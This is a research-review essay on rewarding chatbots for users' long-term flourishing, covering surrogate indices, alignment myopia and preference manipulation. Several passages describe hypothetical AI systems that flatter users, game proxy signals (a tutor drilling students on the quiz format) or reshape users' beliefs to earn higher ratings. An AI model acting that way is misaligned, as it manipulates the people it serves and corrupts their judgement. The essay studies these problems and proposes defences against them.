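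To measure results, companies would ask willing users to answer follow-up questions days or weeks later. Anderson and colleagues suggest two self-report scales, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Because users choose the mode themselves, a company would have to randomly assign versions among those who opt in.

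Suppose a user asks every few days what someone's ambiguous messages mean. "They're probably just busy" is comforting each time, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship. The paper describes three kinds of training signal. The easiest to obtain scores each reply for behavior that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. Like the metrics in ImpactBench, these scores need checking against real outcomes. A harder one to obtain uses a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The hardest compares whole histories and favors those that end in less regret or greater clarity.

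One objection is that companies could get the same benefits by changing the product instead of the training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would keep counteracting those changes. This is plausible, but they did not train a model on any of the three signals, so they have no evidence yet that the opt-in mode would do better.

### Alignment myopia and positive alignment

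Denton and colleagues at Google argue more broadly for looking beyond the next reply. They examine how alignment myopia, the neglect of later effects, affects thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. In each area, users notice the benefit at once and can reward it, while the harm builds up slowly. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise.

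Some of the harms Denton and colleagues describe affect groups. If people get answers on demand instead of working them out, they may contribute less to the knowledge that others rely on. A survey of each user's well-being would miss this, however long the follow-up. Denton and colleagues also point out that results from long-term studies usually come after a model has been built and rarely affect how it is trained.

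In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose a research program with a similar aim. They compare today's safety work to a psychology that studies only illness. Positive alignment would develop AI that remains safe and also actively supports human and ecological flourishing, in ways that users help define. Their measure of "scaffolded success", which is whether a chatbot helps someone finish a task and build the skills to do it alone, comes close to measuring user growth.

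Because long-term data are hard to collect, Laukkonen and colleagues also want early signs that predict flourishing. They suggest changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, or a shift from impulsive wishes to considered ones. They do not test how well these signs predict later outcomes, but economists have a method for predicting long-term outcomes from early signs.

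### Predicting a late outcome from early signals

A surrogate index is a prediction of a late outcome from signals that arrive sooner. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build it from two sets of data. The first comes from people whose early signals and late outcomes researchers already know. It provides the index:

*μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*].

Here *Y* is the late outcome, *S* is the early signals, and *X* is what researchers knew about people beforehand. The formula gives the average outcome among people with the same signals and background. The second set comes from a new experiment in which the late outcome has not happened yet. If the experiment assigned people at random, the estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

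Suppose a developer wants to know how a tutor will affect an exam that students take without AI in six months. The early signals are a quiz after one week and the number of problems students solve alone in the second week. In earlier students' records, the best prediction is

exam score = 20 + 0.5 × quiz score + 2 × problems solved alone.

With the old tutor, students average 60 on the quiz and solve five problems alone, so their predicted exam score is 60. With a new tutor, they average 66 and solve six, so their predicted score is 65. The developer can credit the new tutor with a predicted gain of five points after two weeks instead of waiting six months.

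This works only if the tutor affects exam results entirely through the quiz score and the problems students solve on their own, an assumption called surrogacy. The assumption fails if the new tutor also makes students dislike mathematics and practice less over the following months, because neither signal records that. Athey and colleagues show that the two sets of data alone cannot reveal such a failure. They recommend combining several signals, so that a treatment has fewer ways to affect the outcome unnoticed. They also assume comparability, meaning that the same signals predict the same outcome in both groups of people.

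The coefficients can also be too high. Motivation may lead students to solve more problems and, separately, to do better in exams, in which case getting a student to solve one more problem adds less than two points. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding makes a surrogate index overestimate long-term effects.

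Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training program. They built an index from 18 months of employment, earnings and benefits data, and its estimate of the program's effects over nine years was close to the actual effects. But nobody had designed the program to raise that index.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a test in which a policy was optimized against a surrogate index for revenue. That policy outperformed the company's existing practice, while one trained directly on one to six months of revenue showed no detectable improvement. The researchers could also wait and compare the index with actual revenue over 18 months. The result is encouraging, but a targeting policy has far fewer ways to raise its score than a chatbot that can say anything.

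### How training breaks the prediction

Each update to a chatbot is a new treatment, and the index is based on data from people who never received it. Athey and colleagues give the example of ad clicks, which may predict purchases as long as the ads are informative. But clickbait attracts clicks without making people want the product.

The tutor could do the same with the quiz. Suppose training teaches it to drill students on the quiz format, and their average score rises from 60 to 80 while they still solve five problems alone. The index now predicts an exam score of 70, a gain of ten points, but if the drilling doesn't help in the exam, the real gain is zero. Adding more signals would help until the tutor learned to raise those too.

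Online platforms have faced this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. One participant described how a company might find that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven would rise, but it would become a much weaker predictor of later activity.

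The participants thought that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. At Netflix, results after two weeks and two months would have led to the same launch decision in 95% of 200 tests. The exceptions often involved content quality. When Facebook removed some quality checks for a random group of users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years. All these outcomes measure product use, not user growth.

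Chatbots raise a further difficulty because people keep using them. A surrogate index works for a treatment whose later effects all pass through the early signals, but a tutor goes on affecting students after the second week. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. To learn an index from experiments alone, a platform would need at least as many long-term experiments as the index has signals. A chatbot developer could run several six-month trials at once, but would need new ones as training made the model less like the tested versions.

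The outcome-predicting model that Anderson and colleagues propose has the same weakness. It would help with credit assignment. If the predicted exam score rises from 60 to 62 after one reply, that reply can receive two points. But a reply that raises the predicted score without raising the actual score would receive them too.

### When the chatbot changes the judge

Even a perfect prediction of users' later ratings could be a bad reward, because a chatbot can change the person who gives the rating. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) represents this mathematically by making the value a person places on an outcome depend on their state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter.

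In one example, Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does so anyway, he rates that step −100, but he becomes a believer, is pleased with the change, and rates every later step +100. If it leaves him alone, he rates every step 0. Showing him the theories therefore gives a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. A system that maximizes his total rating over three or more steps will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

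Proposals for a longer horizon have to address manipulation. A longer horizon can expose delayed harms, such as the loss of trust that follows clickbait, but it also gives manipulation more time to work.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to be closer to his brother. The chatbot could help him repair the relationship, a slow process that may fail, or it could persuade him that his brother never mattered much. The second approach might raise his life satisfaction sooner, and he would report the increase honestly on a questionnaire.

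Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards questionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Four differ mainly in which version of the person judges.

| Who judges the AI's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as they were at the start | The AI holds them to views they would have outgrown |
| The person at each moment | The AI changes them so that later ratings are higher |
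| The person at the end | The AI can do anything that the changed person approves of |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI gives up on improving them beyond that |

A reward for low regret relies on the user's judgment at the end, when the chatbot may already have changed what they care about. A chatbot that talked the man out of caring about his brother would be rewarded as long as he stayed persuaded.

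### Removing the incentive to change people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to stop an AI from benefiting when it changes people. They call part of the environment, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers can't easily say what it should be like and deliberately influencing it could do harm.

Normally, an AI's reward depends on its action *a* and the delicate state *Z* that follows, written *R*(*a*, *Z*ₐ). The path-specific objective replaces this with *R*(*a*, *Z*₀), where *Z*₀ is the state that would have followed from a default action, such as doing nothing, so the AI gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing *Z*.

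In their illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The robot can earn 10 points by pushing the person into a river, or 1 point by going the long way round. Under the path-specific objective, the training process calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing them gains nothing, so the robot takes the long way.

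Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated users of a recommender system. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. The simulation made users more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. The method therefore protects people only when the AI's unintended influence is mostly harmless.

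For a tutor, the remedy removes the reward for teaching. Suppose a student would score 40 on an exam without a lesson and 55 after it. An ordinary objective rewards the tutor for the 15-point gain. If knowledge counts as delicate, the path-specific objective instead calculates the score from what the student would have known without the lesson, so it is 40 whatever the tutor does. Carroll and colleagues recognize that influence may be the main purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

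As a compromise, a developer could protect users' preferences and the standards by which they rate themselves, but let the chatbot influence their skills. An AI tutor would then be rewarded when a student learned algebra, but not for persuading the student to expect less of themselves. This is harder to apply to someone who wants to become more patient or less jealous, because that growth includes a change in what they want. The developer would also have to estimate how the user's preferences would have developed without the chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot determine this without further assumptions.

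### Goals, reflection and measurement

One proposal is to let users set the goals. Laukkonen and colleagues call this "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them act in line with their deeper aims. This prevents a company from imposing its idea of a good life, but one person's goals can conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. She gave both instructions, so the assistant can't decide which to follow just by respecting her goals.

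Rewarding a chatbot when users reach their goals would also reward it for suggesting easy ones. Scoring only the original goal would reward it for discouraging a medical student from sensibly changing careers, while scoring the revised goal would reward it for talking struggling students into giving up. Users could write down their goals before their first conversation, and the developer could examine later revisions separately, without counting them as successes or failures.

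A second reply is to allow changes that a person would endorse on reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies this test to reliance on the chatbot. It accepts reliance when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it, but treats the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. Laukkonen and colleagues describe the constitution as based more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions.

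The reflection test suits growth better than a rule that everyone should become independent of AI, but it is hard to turn into a score. For example, Bob would endorse his new beliefs if asked after his conversion. Carroll and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which the AI may influence a person only if every version of that person who could result prefers the AI's behavior to inaction. Teaching algebra to a student who wants to learn it would probably pass, since the student would want the lessons both before and after them. Bob's conversion would fail, as would helping a heavy gambler who doesn't want to stop, even if he would later be grateful.

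The third reply is to keep long-term outcomes out of training and use them only for evaluation. But the chatbot would still learn from approval, which Anderson and colleagues want to change. Choosing versions by their follow-up results would also optimize for those results, though far less strongly than training on them would.

Which reply is best depends on how well-being is measured. Users can choose the skills they want to develop, and a developer can train the model on tests of those skills while reserving other tests to check the results. Life satisfaction and regret are safer to measure than to use as training targets.

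### Paternalism, privacy and commercial incentives

A chatbot that promotes growth needs some idea of what counts as growth, and users may not share it. Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by proposing that users get choices, explanations and the right to overrule the chatbot. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want auditors to check them. People who enjoy flattery also have little reason to opt in to a coaching mode, so it may miss many of those it could help most.

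Laukkonen and colleagues ask who has the standing to define flourishing, and they favor having many communities and institutions define it rather than one company. In one project they describe, a demographically representative group of about a thousand people helped write principles for a model developed with Anthropic. The model showed less social bias and performed equally well on benchmarks. Such a group can agree on general principles but can't decide individual cases, such as whether a particular user should leave her job.

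Follow-up data would connect private conversations with what later happened in a person's marriage, work or health, which reveals much more about the person than a short skills test does. Anderson and colleagues want companies to collect as little as possible, with consent and privacy protections. They add that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits this. But a surrogate index becomes more credible with more signals, and companies would have to record each one. The paper also proposes that the mode detect patterns such as lost sleep or growing dependence, which would require it to track users across many conversations.

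Companies also have financial reasons to prefer an objective other than users' long-term well-being. Those that charge by usage earn more from longer conversations, and recommender companies have often treated retention as "long-term value". Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode is optimized for and to repeat the same well-being tests after every major update. That would make it harder for a company to sell a product as a coach when it was trained to bring people back. A flat subscription would remove the reward for extra messages, but the company would still earn more from users who renewed.
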